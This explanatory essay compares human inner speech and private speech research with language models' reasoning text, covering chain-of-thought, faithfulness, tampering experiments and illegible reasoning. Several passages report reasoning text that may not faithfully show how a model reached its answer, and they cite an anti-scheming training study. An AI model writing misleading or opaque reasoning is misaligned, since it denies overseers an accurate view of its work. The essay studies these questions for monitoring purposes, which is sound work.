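# Inner speech research as a model for language model reasoning text

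## What are inner speech and a language model's reasoning text?

Inner speech is the silent talk that people address to themselves. Psychologists have studied it for about a century and philosophers for much longer. *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, opens with Plato's definition of thinking as the talk the soul has with itself. Since 2022, language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next, have done something that looks similar. Before they answer a question, they write out steps towards the answer, sometimes at great length, and continue from what they have written. This writing is their reasoning text. People who monitor models for safety read it in the hope of learning what the models are doing, so it matters what sort of thing it is. Inner speech researchers have spent decades on a parallel question about people,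 which is how the words in someone's head relate to that person's thinking.

### Silent talk, audible talk and thought

Someone who silently repeats "milk, eggs, bread" on the way to the shop is using inner speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines it, in terms meant to be acceptable to all sides, as a mental phenomenon that is tied to a natural language such as English or Japanese and is often available to introspection, meaning that the person can know about it in a way that nobody else can. Inner speech need not come in whole sentences. Someone who finds her lost keys may silently say just "Here!", and psychologists use the word condensation for how much people shorten inner speech compared with speech to others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a range from inner speech with tone, accent and pitch to a more abstract kind in which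 the sounds of the words have faded or gone.

Private speech is talking to oneself aloud. Preschool children do it a lot. A four-year-old doing a jigsaw might say "this one goes there, no, other way round". Adults do it too, for example when they count off phone, keys and wallet before leaving the house. According to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, private speech turns into silent inner speech as a child grows, a process called internalisation.

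An occurrent thought is one that happens at a particular moment. A man may believe for years, even while he sleeps, that the bins go out on Thursday, but he has an occurrent thought when he hears the lorry on Thursday morning and realises the bins are still by the back door. Such thoughts often seem to come in inner speech ("the bins!"), and philosophers disagree about whether the silent words are the thought, express it or aid it.

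### How a model comes to write before it answers

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. When a user types a question, the network runs all the question's tokens through a long series of calculations and produces a probability for every token that might come next. This run is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. A simple routine then picks a token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. The next pass takes in the question plus that token and predicts another, and so on until the answer is complete. The text that a pass can draw on, including the model's own earlier output, is called the context window.

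Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in one line:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here S₀ is the user's question, M is the network, and ⊕ means "add to the end". Each pass can do only a limited amount of computation, so the model can do more computation on a hard problem only by taking more passes. Only the tokens carry over from one pass to the next. Engineers do store activations between passes to save time, but the network would compute the same activations again from the same tokens. A later pass can therefore use work the network did at earlier words, including results that do not appear in the text.

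For years models mostly used this loop to go straight to the answer, though a few researchers had trained them to write intermediate steps first. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) records an early name for such steps, "scratchpads", from Maxwell Nye and colleagues, who worked mainly with computer programs. A simpler method from Google caught on. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large enough model needs no extra training. When the question followed a few worked examples with the steps spelled out, the model wrote out steps too. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. After examples with bare answers, the model answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

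In the first version of their paper, from January 2022, Wei and colleagues report results for a model with 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Writing out reasoning steps before the answer raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, from 6.3% to 14.8%. Accuracy stayed near 6% when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer. The gain in this early model therefore seems to have depended on writing the steps in words and before the answer.

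The same paper named these steps. Wei and colleagues granted that the text looked like a solution and could be read as one, but they preferred "chain of thought" because it "mimics a step-by-step thought process", and because solutions and explanations typically come after an answer. The first version of the paper defined a chain of thought as short sentences that mimic the reasoning a person might go through, while the revised abstract describes it only as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They left open whether the network is really "reasoning". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, remark that the title of Wei and colleagues' paper does not reflect this caution.

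Newer models write such steps without examples because developers train them to. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. This makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) mentions a 2022 forerunner, STaR, which generated reasoning, kept what ended in the correct answer and trained the model further on it. The paper also notes that this sort of training favours text that helps to produce a correct answer, but does not require the text to be a valid derivation of that answer, let alone a true account of how the network reached it.

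Models trained in this way are called reasoning models. They mark off their reasoning with special tokens. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out that the same network writes the same kind of text throughout, and software sends the reasoning part to a separate place. Models learn during training where to put their reasoning. Ronacher reports that some older models, with their reasoning switched off, wrote it into a command-line tool instead and discarded the output. Companies that keep their models closed usually hide the reasoning from users. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide covering models such as GPT-5.5, the hidden tokens still take up room in the context window, but they are removed between the steps of a conversation, while the questions and answers stay.

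Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning text from reasoning tokens. Reasoning text is what the model writes before its answer, taken as words with their ordinary meaning. Reasoning tokens are the same sequence taken as input to the network, whatever it may mean to a human reader. The ordinary meaning of the words could differ from the role the tokens play in the model's computation. In a thought experiment by Levy and colleagues, a procedure computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence that turns up in counting problems), each from the ones before. It adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one back. The written sequence would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead a reader even though the procedure works correctly. However, Levy and colleagues also mention that models may well tend to use words in their ordinary sense, because they learned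 from vast amounts of human writing.

### Three readings of one line

A user asks a model for 47 × 36, which most people would work out on paper. The model correctly writes that 47 × 30 = 1410, that 47 × 6 = 282, and that the total is 1692, then gives 1692 as its answer. There are three positions on what function the written 282 serves.

On the thought reading, writing the reasoning text and reading it back is part of the model's thinking. When the model writes 282, it is carrying out a step of the calculation, much as a person who multiplies with a pencil does some of the work on paper. On this view, the line is the nearest thing the model has to an occurrent thought, and removing it would remove part of the thinking.

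According to the record reading, the thinking happens inside forward passes and the text reports it, accurately or not. The network works out 47 × 6, or perhaps the whole product, in its activations, and "282" records the result. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an optimistic version, in which reasoning text would serve as "a sort of thought logging". A pessimistic version appears in the title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). Faithfulness is how accurately the text reports what produced the answer, and text can look tidy even when its faithfulness is very low.

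On the message reading, the text is a communication from the model to itself at a later step. A whiteboard analogy from Levy and colleagues helps explain this. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would soon start leaving yourself intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else could follow. On this reading, 282 is such a note, written in an earlier pass and read in a later one. Levy and colleagues, however, call the tokens a computational state, which they contrast with a medium of communication.

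*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) distinguishes "load-bearing" reasoning from plausible narration written after the model has committed to an answer. A single long text could easily contain both, so the same interpretation need not apply to every line.

In one possible experiment, the experimenter stops the model just after it writes 282, changes the figure to 292, and lets it continue. The question and the first line stay the same.

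| Reading | What the figure 282 is | Total after the change to 292 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | a step of the calculation | 1702 |
| Record | a report of a calculation done inside the network | 1692 |
| Message | a note for a later pass | 1702 |

On the thought reading, the calculation now uses the altered figure, and 1410 + 292 is 1702. On the message reading, a later pass accepts the altered figure as an earlier pass's result and inherits the error. On the record reading, the answer should not change, because altering a record of a calculation does not alter the calculation. The generation loop allows this outcome because the edit leaves the activations for all earlier text unchanged, so if the network had already worked out 282 or 1692 by then, later passes can still use that result.

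Both results would be more ambiguous than the table suggests. A model might return 1692 because it rechecked 47 × 6 and corrected the figure, as a careful person would correct a slip in her own notes. That outcome fits all three readings, so the experimenter has to check whether the model wrote down a correction. A total of 1702 is stronger evidence, because it shows that the written figure can affect the answer. But a model that had already computed 1692 internally might still answer 1702 to match the text. Researchers have tried this kind of tampering on real models, and Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which models disregarded details of text they had generated.

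A deeper limit is that tampering of this sort cannot distinguish the thought reading from the message reading, since both predict 1702. Someone working a sum on paper and someone finishing a colleague's sum will both go wrong if a figure is changed without their noticing. The two readings differ over where the thinking happens. On the message reading, one pass has arrived at 282 before the figure appears, and a later pass has to interpret the figure, as a person interprets a note. On the thought reading, there is no gap between having the thought and writing it. Deciding between them requires other evidence, such as whether anything in the network treats the line as coming from someone.

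### Why the comparison tempts, and where it may mislead

Most people who multiply 47 × 36 in their head will work out that 47 × 30 is 1410, then repeat "fourteen ten" to themselves while they work out 47 × 6, because otherwise they forget it. The philosopher Wade Munroe has based an argument on cases like this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. On his account, the person keeps repeating only the sound of the number word, and she has to interpret that sound as a number again when she needs it. If he is right, the silent words are essential to the reasoning. The model's 1410 is similar, because a result is put into words, stays there during other work, and is then used again. The example also shows that the thought and message readings are hard to separate in people too.

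*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* compares chain-of-thought models to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning, and says models that keep their intermediate steps out of their output are "reminiscent" of inner speech. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls the hidden reasoning of such models an inner monologue and likens it to what people report when they reflect on their own states. The vocabulary encourages the comparison, which is a reason for some suspicion. LaCroix and colleagues argue that terms such as "chain of thought" combine a narrow technical sense with a rich everyday one, so a writer can benefit from the everyday sense and retreat to the technical one when someone objects. Other terms are no more neutral, since "trace" suggests a record and "scratchpad" suggests notes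 to oneself.

Inner speech and reasoning text differ greatly. Inner speech usually has a voice-like quality, while reasoning text is a string of tokens that no one pronounces. Inner speech also occurs in a creature with a body. Buckner writes that a language model on its own lacks memories that last from one session to the next, stable senses, a visual imagination, emotional reactions rooted in a body, and lasting goals. He allows that this list fits early models such as GPT-3 better than recent ones. Even so, a person who stops talking to herself halfway through a sum can still use the rest of her mind. Levy and colleagues make a similar point about the word "scratchpad", noting that people use one to supplement their memory, while for the model the tokens are all that passes from one cycle to the next.

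Inner speech and reasoning text also differ in privacy. Nobody else can hear a person's inner speech, so psychologists rely largely on what people tell them about it. Reasoning text is stored in a file. A company may keep it from customers, but its own staff can read it, and anyone can read the reasoning text of an open model. In this respect, reasoning text is closer to private speech, such as a child talking aloud to herself while doing a jigsaw, than to inner speech. Experimenters can also edit reasoning text directly, which no one has done with inner speech, for example by changing 282 to 292 in a sum.

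## Does reasoning text develop and read the way inner speech does?

Children talk to themselves aloud before they do it silently, so psychologists can listen to what may be an early form of inner speech. Vygotsky was sure it was, and much of what researchers now say about the form of inner speech comes from his account of how it develops. He worked out this account in a dispute with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had described children's self-talk in the 1920s.

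### Piaget and Vygotsky on why children talk to themselves

Piaget called this talk egocentric speech. He meant remarks that a child addresses to nobody in particular and that get no fitting reply, such as the commentary of a child drawing at a table among other children who are doing the same. In Piaget's view, young children do not yet take the hearer's point of view, so they don't adapt their words to anyone. He thought the talk accompanies what the child is doing without affecting it, fades as the child learns to adapt to other people, and is gone by seven or eight.

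Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, reversed the direction of development, arguing that all speech starts as speech with other people and later divides into speech for others and speech for oneself. A three-year-old's private speech sounds like conversation because the two have only just begun to separate. As they separate further, the child no longer needs to say the words aloud, and eventually she could hardly do so, because speech for oneself has taken on a form that does not suit listeners. Piaget had seen private speech become rarer and concluded that it was dying out. Vygotsky compared this to concluding that a child has stopped counting because she no longer counts on her fingers.

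The two accounts make different predictions about private speech in the years before it disappears. If it were a leftover of immaturity, it should become easier to follow as children get older. Vygotsky reports that it becomes harder to follow. At three, it differs little from talk to other people. At seven, when hardly any of it is left, it differs most and is hardest for others to understand.

Vygotsky and his colleagues also put obstacles in children's way. A child about to draw would find no paper, or no pencil of the right colour. Egocentric remarks then made up almost twice their usual share of the children's speech. Daniel Gregory (2022) retells two of the cases in *How not to decide whether inner speech is speech*. One child who could not find a blue pencil announced a plan to use the red one and wet it so that it would go dark and look blue, then did so. A boy of five and a half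 was drawing a streetcar when his pencil broke. He muttered "It's broken", took up watercolours and drew a broken streetcar after an accident. The second case is better evidence that words can guide what a child does, because the boy's remark seems to have changed the subject of his picture. The other child may have had the plan before putting it into words.

Vygotsky regarded a different set of experiments as decisive. He measured how much of a child's speech was egocentric during ordinary play with other children, then removed one feature that egocentric speech shares with conversation and measured again. If egocentric speech came from a failure to adapt to others, as Piaget thought, it should increase when the child has nobody to adapt to.

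| What the child lost | How the experimenters arranged it | Egocentric speech that remained |
|---|---|---|
| The impression that others understood | Play among children who were deaf or spoke another language | None in most cases, about an eighth in the rest |
| Company | Unfamiliar children, a table in the corner, or an empty room | About a sixth |
| A voice that others could hear | A large hall, an orchestra or other loud noise, or an order to whisper | A little under a fifth |

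The talk fell sharply every time, which is difficult for Piaget's early theory to explain. But a simpler explanation than Vygotsky's is that the children may have just been talking to each other, badly, and stopped when it became obvious that nobody could hear or understand. Vygotsky describes a man at a desk who keeps talking to someone behind him after that person has left the room. The man seems to be talking to himself, but he thinks he is in a conversation. Vygotsky replied that the child's case is mixed, because her talk already works as speech for herself although she doesn't yet distinguish it from speech to others. The experiments support the claim that young children's private speech needs a possible audience. They give much weaker support to the claim that it later becomes inner speech, since nobody followed the same children until they stopped talking to themselves aloud.

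Piaget (1962) answered Vygotsky's criticism long after Vygotsky's death. He regretted having published his book on children's language before *The Child's Conception of the World*, because readers would have understood him better in the opposite order. In *Thinking and Speaking*, another English version of Vygotsky's book, an editor's note to the chapter on Piaget warns that the criticism hardly applies to Piaget's later theories.

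### What later studies support

Later research has largely confirmed Vygotsky's outline. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Geva and Fernyhough, 2019) puts the peak of private speech between ages four and seven, with a gradual decline in middle childhood. Gregory describes a 2003 study in which Adam Winsler and Jack Naglieri gave a problem-solving task to participants aged 5 to 17. Whispering and muttering rose from 13.4% among five-year-olds to 28.2% among nine-year-olds, then fell among older children. Whispering and muttering are the intermediate stage one would expect if speech gradually becomes silent, although they peaked later than Vygotsky's timetable suggests.

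Hewes and Evans found in 1978 that children talk to themselves more when a task is harder, according to Ben Gaskin's *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines*, a set of workshop slides comparing children with language models. Piaget's early theory gives no reason why they should. *Inner Speech*, a 2015 review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, describes a study that links audible and silent self-talk more directly. Children had to plan how to move rings between poles to match a pattern. Those who used more private speech to guide themselves also tended to mix up similar-sounding words more in a memory test, a sign that they were silently rehearsing the words.

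The same review corrects Vygotsky on some points. Children also use private speech in pretend play, to practise language and to rehearse encounters with other people. Toddlers may be able to hold the sounds of words in mind from as early as 18 months, before private speech appears, which would mean that private speech is not what first makes silent words possible. Defenders of Vygotsky answer that his theory is about how children come to use words to direct themselves, not about the abilities that silent words require.

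Gregory looked up the evidence that Vygotsky cited and found it weaker than its reputation. Vygotsky was dying of tuberculosis as he wrote and left many references incomplete. He claimed, for instance, that adults who solve a problem aloud sound strikingly like children talking to themselves, and credited an experiment by the American behaviourist John B. Watson. The passages he most likely meant, in Watson's 1919 textbook, contain no such experiment. Watson observes that some adults move their lips when they read or think, and he speculates that silent speech, if anyone could record it, might be too abbreviated to recognise. Vygotsky's reference for the obstacle experiments is to a paper of little more than a page, which does not give the children's ages.

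Gregory's objection to Vygotsky's argument would hold even if all the observations were correct. Vygotsky claims that inner speech replaces private speech as a child grows, and that nothing fundamental changes, so inner speech is private speech without the sound. The observations are relevant only to the first claim. Suppose inner speech is instead imagined speech, which is no more a kind of speaking than imagining a swim is a kind of swimming. Private speech would still decline at the same age, and inner speech would still take over the same jobs. Gregory does not defend this rival theory, but he shows that Vygotsky's observations fit it equally well. Similarly, when engineers train a model to stop writing its steps, evidence that internal computation has replaced the written steps does not show that it is the same kind of process.

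### How speech changes on its way inward

Watson thought that speech becomes inner speech simply by getting quieter, from talk to whisper to silence. Vygotsky thought that its function changes first, then its form, and that it becomes silent last. Someone talking to herself already knows the subject, so she can leave it out. She might watch a pan of milk and silently say "boiling over" without mentioning the milk. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough compare the result to speech in note form.

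They also describe Vygotsky's view that in inner speech, a word's personal sense comes to outweigh its dictionary meaning. Their example is "interview", which in conversation might refer only to an appointment next week, but in inner speech can also carry the worry, the hopes and the need to prepare. Words may also combine into hybrids that stand for a complicated idea. An outsider who could hear such speech would understand little of it, even if every word were familiar.

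Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist who co-wrote that review, divides these changes into four levels. The child begins with external dialogue, which is ordinary conversation, and moves on to private speech. The third level is expanded inner speech, which is silent but keeps the sounds, the sentences and much of the back-and-forth of conversation. The last, condensed inner speech, loses most of the sound and grammar and approaches what Vygotsky described as thinking in pure meanings. Adults can move between levels in either direction. Fernyhough proposes that they normally use the condensed form, and that stress or a hard problem brings back the expanded form and sometimes talking aloud.

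Some evidence suggests that inner speech is abbreviated. *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* (Fernyhough and Borghi, 2023) reports that marathon and half-marathon runners talk to themselves in shorter and more repetitive phrases when the pressure is low. Gaskin lists a 1990 estimate that inner speech written out in full would come to about 4,000 words a minute. No one can speak nearly that fast, so either people leave out most of the words or much of their thinking is never in words.

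Psychologists usually measure the form of inner speech by asking people about it. The revised Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire scores people on five dimensions. Condensation and dialogicality (how much inner speech resembles a conversation, with questions and replies) come from Vygotsky. The other three are hearing other people's voices, criticising oneself, and encouraging or directing oneself. Researchers have found the same dimensions in Spanish and Hebrew versions of the questionnaire.

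Fernyhough and Borghi acknowledge that another method, in which people carry a beeper and describe what they were experiencing just before it went off, has not always strongly supported condensation. People may find it hard to recognise a nearly wordless remark as speech, or condensation may be rarer than the theory implies. Gregory (2017), in *Is inner speech dialogic?*, argues against the theory that inner speech is dialogic.

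### Where a model's reasoning text comes from

A model's reasoning text, like a child's private speech, begins with other people's language. But a child learns to speak from people who look at her, answer her and notice when she has misunderstood, and on Vygotsky's account she later has this kind of exchange with herself. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token in writing meant for someone else. Gaskin points out that most of this writing is by adults, that it probably contains few of the self-evident remarks children make, and that it differs in form from inner speech. People have written down very little of their inner speech, so a model has few examples of it to learn from.

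The worked examples that Wei and colleagues put before their questions are a little closer to a child's experience. Vygotsky used the term zone of proximal development for the tasks that a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. An adult helping with a jigsaw asks "Which pieces have a straight edge?", and in time the child asks herself the same question. The examples, however, helped the model only while they were in the prompt, because a prompt does not change the network.

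After reinforcement learning, a model keeps writing out its steps even when no one has shown it an example, as a child keeps asking about straight edges after the adult has left. But the child is taking over one side of an exchange she has been part of, whereas the model's training only rewards correct answers, so nobody needs to have asked the questions in its reasoning text.

The comparison with inner speech works better for what the words do. Vygotsky thought that words let a child direct her own attention. In one of his studies, four- and five-year-olds had to press a particular key for each picture, and their fingers hovered between the keys while they decided. When the experimenters marked each key with a sign, the hovering stopped. Gaskin suggests that a model does something comparable when it writes a token, because later passes can use that token and weigh the rest of the text differently.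 He presents this as an analogy to be judged by whether it is fruitful, and does not claim that the two processes are the same.

### Training the written steps away

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tested whether a model can internalize its written chain of thought (CoT), the way children may internalize private speech as they grow. They first trained a model to write out its steps in full. Then they removed a few tokens from the beginning of the steps and trained the model further to reach the same answer from the shorter text. They repeated this until no steps were left and the model went straight from question to answer.

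With this method, GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by later standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. The same model could not get beyond four-digit numbers when trained only on questions and answers. Mistral 7B, a larger model, answered over half of the GSM8K word problems correctly without writing steps. The models had evidently learned something from the written steps that they could still use once the steps were gone.

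*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined what had replaced the written steps in a small model that learned multiplication this way. The model computed products of pairs of digits inside the network, kept them at earlier positions in the text, and retrieved them when it needed them for a digit of the answer. Other researchers have trained models to pass on activations in place of written steps, which is closer to reasoning without words. Most commercial reasoning models, by contrast, write far more than their predecessors did.

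Deng and colleagues used Vygotsky's term, internalisation, for this process. Gregory's distinction between replacement and sameness suggests it may not be the process Vygotsky described. In the multiplication model, something inside the network has clearly replaced the written steps. But a child who has stopped muttering "carry the two" can usually still say it silently, and can say it aloud again if the sum gets difficult. The trained network produces no words, silent or otherwise, before the answer, and its training does nothing to preserve the ability to write the steps.

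A closer human parallel may be a game devised by Vygotsky's colleague Alexei Leontiev. As Gaskin describes it, players aged five to twenty-seven had to answer questions without using certain colour words, and some of them got coloured cards as an aid. The cards made little difference to preschoolers, who did not know how to use them, but schoolchildren did much better with them. Adults did about equally well with or without them, which Vygotsky explained by suggesting that they had replaced the cards with reminders of their own. Like the model's written steps, the cards were an external aid that people could eventually do without, but the reminders that replaced them were not necessarily silent versions of the cards.

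### Thought before speech

The largest difference in origin arises earlier in development. Vygotsky held that thought and speech have separate roots. Apes can solve problems and make expressive sounds, but in apes the two abilities are unconnected. Human infants go through a stage of speech without thought, when they babble and call out, and a stage of thought without speech, when they might work out how to pull a blanket to reach a toy. Later the two lines of development meet, and the child begins to think in words and use words to express thoughts. Private speech is useful to her partly because she already has some practical intelligence for the words to organise.

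A language model has no stage of intelligence before language. Some models also learn from images and sound, but they train mainly on text, and they acquired whatever problem-solving ability they have while learning to continue text. Vygotsky's theory explains how words transform an intelligence that already exists, so it does not readily explain a system whose intelligence, such as it is, came from words.

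The computer scientist Peter Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, uses Vygotsky to question this picture. He argues that a language model does not think in language as educated adults do, but does what Vygotsky's circle called primitive thinking, which works with practices, or familiar courses of action. He illustrates this partly with interviews of peasants who had never been to school. One of them grouped objects by what people do with them. Asked which of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet belonged together, he included the log. When told that the other three were tools, he replied that without wood there was nothing to build.

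Wallis argues that, in the same way, a model that plays chess by continuing a list of moves is completing the performance of a good game. It need not have any idea of a knight as an object that has moved from one square to another. He supports this with a simulated robot that finds its way through a maze by recalling what it did last time, without a map or an explicit goal. In a companion paper, *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026), he says that models use language without understanding it. In his account, a model that has never tasted glue can advise putting it on pizza because it is carrying out the practice of convincing people.

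If Wallis is right, thought and speech have separate roots in language models too, though in a different form. A model would have fluent speech and a wordless feel for what usually comes next, but it would still have to learn to use words as symbols for things. Training on step-by-step solutions could then be part of how it learns this, much as Vygotsky thought children learned abstract reasoning from adults.

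The weak point is the step from what completion could do to what language models do. The robot shows that remembered sequences can be enough to get through a maze, and a chess program could work the same way. But researchers can look inside a network to see whether it does. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that they could work out the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations to match a different position, the moves it predicted changed too. The network had learned something like an internal board from the lists of moves.

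### Full sentences, clipped notes and several voices

Unlike condensed inner speech, most reasoning text names its subject and uses complete sentences, and an outsider can usually follow it. The calculation of 47 × 36 that opened this comparison, for example, had complete equations in a sensible order. On Fernyhough's scale, such text is closest to a young child's private speech, which still looks like talk to others. Reasoning text probably takes this form because the model learned from finished writing, as Gaskin's point about training text suggests.

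Reinforcement learning can make reasoning text hard to read. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote passages that neither people nor other models could easily follow. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. Even the models with garbled reasoning wrote readable final answers.

Reasoning text develops in a way that resembles Vygotsky's account of inner speech. He thought that speech for oneself and speech for others begin as one form and become different because they serve different purposes. A language model also starts with one way of writing. Developers then train it on answers that people have to read and on reasoning text that only has to lead to a correct answer, and the two styles diverge.

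Reasoning text also uses some words in unusual ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's model o3 used ordinary English words, such as "disclaim" and "overshadow", in places where their ordinary meaning made little sense. This somewhat resembles personal sense outweighing dictionary meaning in inner speech. But we can ask a person what "interview" means to her and get an answer about nerves and preparation. Nobody has a comparable way to find out what "overshadow" contributes in o3, or whether it contributes anything, and a word that had become a verbal tic would look much the same on the page.

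Developers can also shorten reasoning text on purpose, since every token takes time and costs money. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a reward that favours the shorter of several correct attempts and penalises long attempts that end in a wrong answer. This resembles the condensation of inner speech, because in both cases whoever produces the words also uses them and can omit what is already available. A woman watching the milk can leave out "the milk" in her inner speech because she has it in front of her, and a model can leave out what the question has already said because the question is still in its context window.

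*Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) mentions studies in which people talked aloud to themselves a lot when they first struggled with a task, and less as they got better at it. A model trained on many similar problems might likewise need to write less reasoning text for each one.

The clearest difference between inner speech and reasoning text is how they change with difficulty. On Fernyhough's account, condensation is reversible, and people spell their thoughts out again when a task gets hard. Jose found that the reasoning text of the models he examined became less legible on harder questions. A model may well write more on a hard problem without spelling out its steps more fully. If this result holds up, the illegible text looks like condensed inner speech but changes in the opposite way as problems get harder. Deliberately shortened text might behave differently again, and a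 good test would be whether a model trained to be brief returns to full sentences when a problem is too hard for short notes.

Reasoning text seems to have something like dialogicality. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning text of models such as DeepSeek-R1 with that of similar models without reasoning training. The reasoning models more often asked and answered their own questions, switched perspective, and raised conflicting viewpoints and then reconciled them. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, and these conversational patterns still increased.

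That last result complicates a simple comparison with children. Vygotsky thought inner speech was conversational because children internalise conversations they have had. The models had read plenty of conversations, including arguments on internet forums, and may have drawn the material from them. But the increase came from the reward, which suggests that arguing both sides is a good way to catch mistakes. People might talk to themselves in dialogue for the same reason, whatever role their early conversations played. The word "voices" needs a little care, because another language model labelled much of the text, and a single author can raise an objection and answer it.

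### A language model playing a child

Liang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between children's private speech and a model's. They used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to see what a model would do without special training in writing steps. A prompt told it that it was a three- or four-year-old child in a room with building blocks on the floor and nobody to talk to. The model then produced 20 short responses, each continuing from the last, and the researchers repeated the procedure eight times. They removed descriptions of actions, such as walking over to the blocks, which left 509 remarks like "Ooo, blocky!".

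Two researchers sorted the remarks into ten categories from earlier work on children, including descriptions of the task, plans, questions, commands to oneself and exclamations. They compared the proportions with those in two samples of children aged three and four. One sample had 32 children, from a 2003 study by Winsler and colleagues, and the other had 18 Turkish children, from a 2021 study by Uçar and Sofu. The model's proportions had almost no correlation with those in the first sample (0.01) but a strong correlation with those in the second (0.93).

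The two samples of children correlated at only 0.13, so there was no single pattern of children's private speech for the model to match. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks. The children in the first study had to reproduce a particular construction with an adult's help, while the Turkish children played freely, as the prompt invited GPT-4o to do. With only ten categories, one large category can produce most of a correlation. Descriptions of the task or the surroundings made up 48.8% of the model's remarks and were far more common among the Turkish children than in the first sample. The model's 0.93 correlation with the Turkish children may therefore largely reflect this shared tendency.

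An even higher correlation would be weak evidence of how a language model talks to itself, because the model was imitating a child. Its training data includes many stories in which small children talk as they play, and the prompt asked for more of the same. A novelist could write such remarks for a four-year-old character, and no one would take them as a sample of the novelist's own inner speech. The remarks also didn't help the model do anything, since it had no blocks, no tower to build and no mistakes to correct. Liang and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves, and call it the prompt paradox.

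The researchers tried to get around this problem with a second, exploratory study. They gave an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, lists of 100, 200 or 300 items and told it to recall them in order. The prompt didn't mention strategies or feelings. The model inserted stray remarks among the items, including "its a more challenge" and "as best you can". With seven items, it recalled the list perfectly and made no remarks. The researchers compare this with children, who talk to themselves more when a task is hard. This design is much closer to Vygotsky's, since the prompt didn't ask for self-talk and the researchers varied the difficulty. But the model could also produce these fragments because it loses its place in a very long list and repeats phrases that often surround such exercises. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have to show that the model recalls more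 of the list when it makes the remarks than when it doesn't.

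## Is inner speech thinking itself or the expression of thinking?

Vygotsky's account of how inner speech develops leaves open how a person's silent words relate to her thinking. Suppose a woman at a bus stop silently says "I left the oven on" and runs home. She may have realised this first and then put it into words. The words may have helped her think, for example by keeping the oven in mind while she decided what to do. Or saying the sentence may itself have been the realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups philosophers' views in a similar way, into those on which inner speech expresses thoughts, facilitates them, or at least sometimes is a thought. These views are compatible, and several philosophers hold more than one.

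### Thoughts that come before the words

In 1975, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an unspoken mental language, often called Mentalese, with its own symbols and grammar. One of his arguments was that a child could not learn her first language unless she already had something to think in. If he is right, "I left the oven on" can only be the English expression of a thought in Mentalese. Munroe, in *Talking to Ourselves*, objects that defenders of Mentalese have no plausible account of how a brain would implement it. He thinks that if thought needs a language, English or Japanese is enough.

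The psycholinguist Willem Levelt arrived at a similar order of events by studying ordinary speech. In his 1989 model, a speaker first forms a message made of concepts, not yet words. She then chooses words, arranges them into a sentence, works out how they sound, and moves her tongue and lips. If inner speech is the same process without the last step, it also starts from a message.

Jackendoff and Lobina (2020), in *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech*, agree that the thought comes first but disagree about how much the words contribute. Ray Jackendoff, a linguist, points out that a sentence's meaning can include something its words leave out. In his example, one waiter tells another, "The ham sandwich over in the corner wants more coffee." Both understand that the customer who ordered the sandwich wants coffee, although the sentence doesn't mention a customer.

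Jackendoff also claims that when people talk, aloud or silently, they are conscious only of the sounds, along with a feeling that the sounds mean something. Anyone can count the syllables in a sentence, but specialists still disagree about how to analyse the simplest meanings. A person can silently say "otkin adarab utal", which has sounds but no meaning, and experience it as something like language. When a word is on the tip of her tongue, by contrast, she has the meaning, and can reject "salacious" when somebody suggests it, but the word doesn't come to mind. Jackendoff concludes that reasoning takes place in unconscious structures of meaning, and that speech sounds are the wrong sort of unit for it.

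The tip-of-the-tongue case supports the expression view because it suggests that people can have a meaning in mind before they have its word. The trouble specialists have in analysing meanings is weaker evidence, because people can be aware of something without knowing how it is structured. For example, most of us recognise faces without being able to say how.

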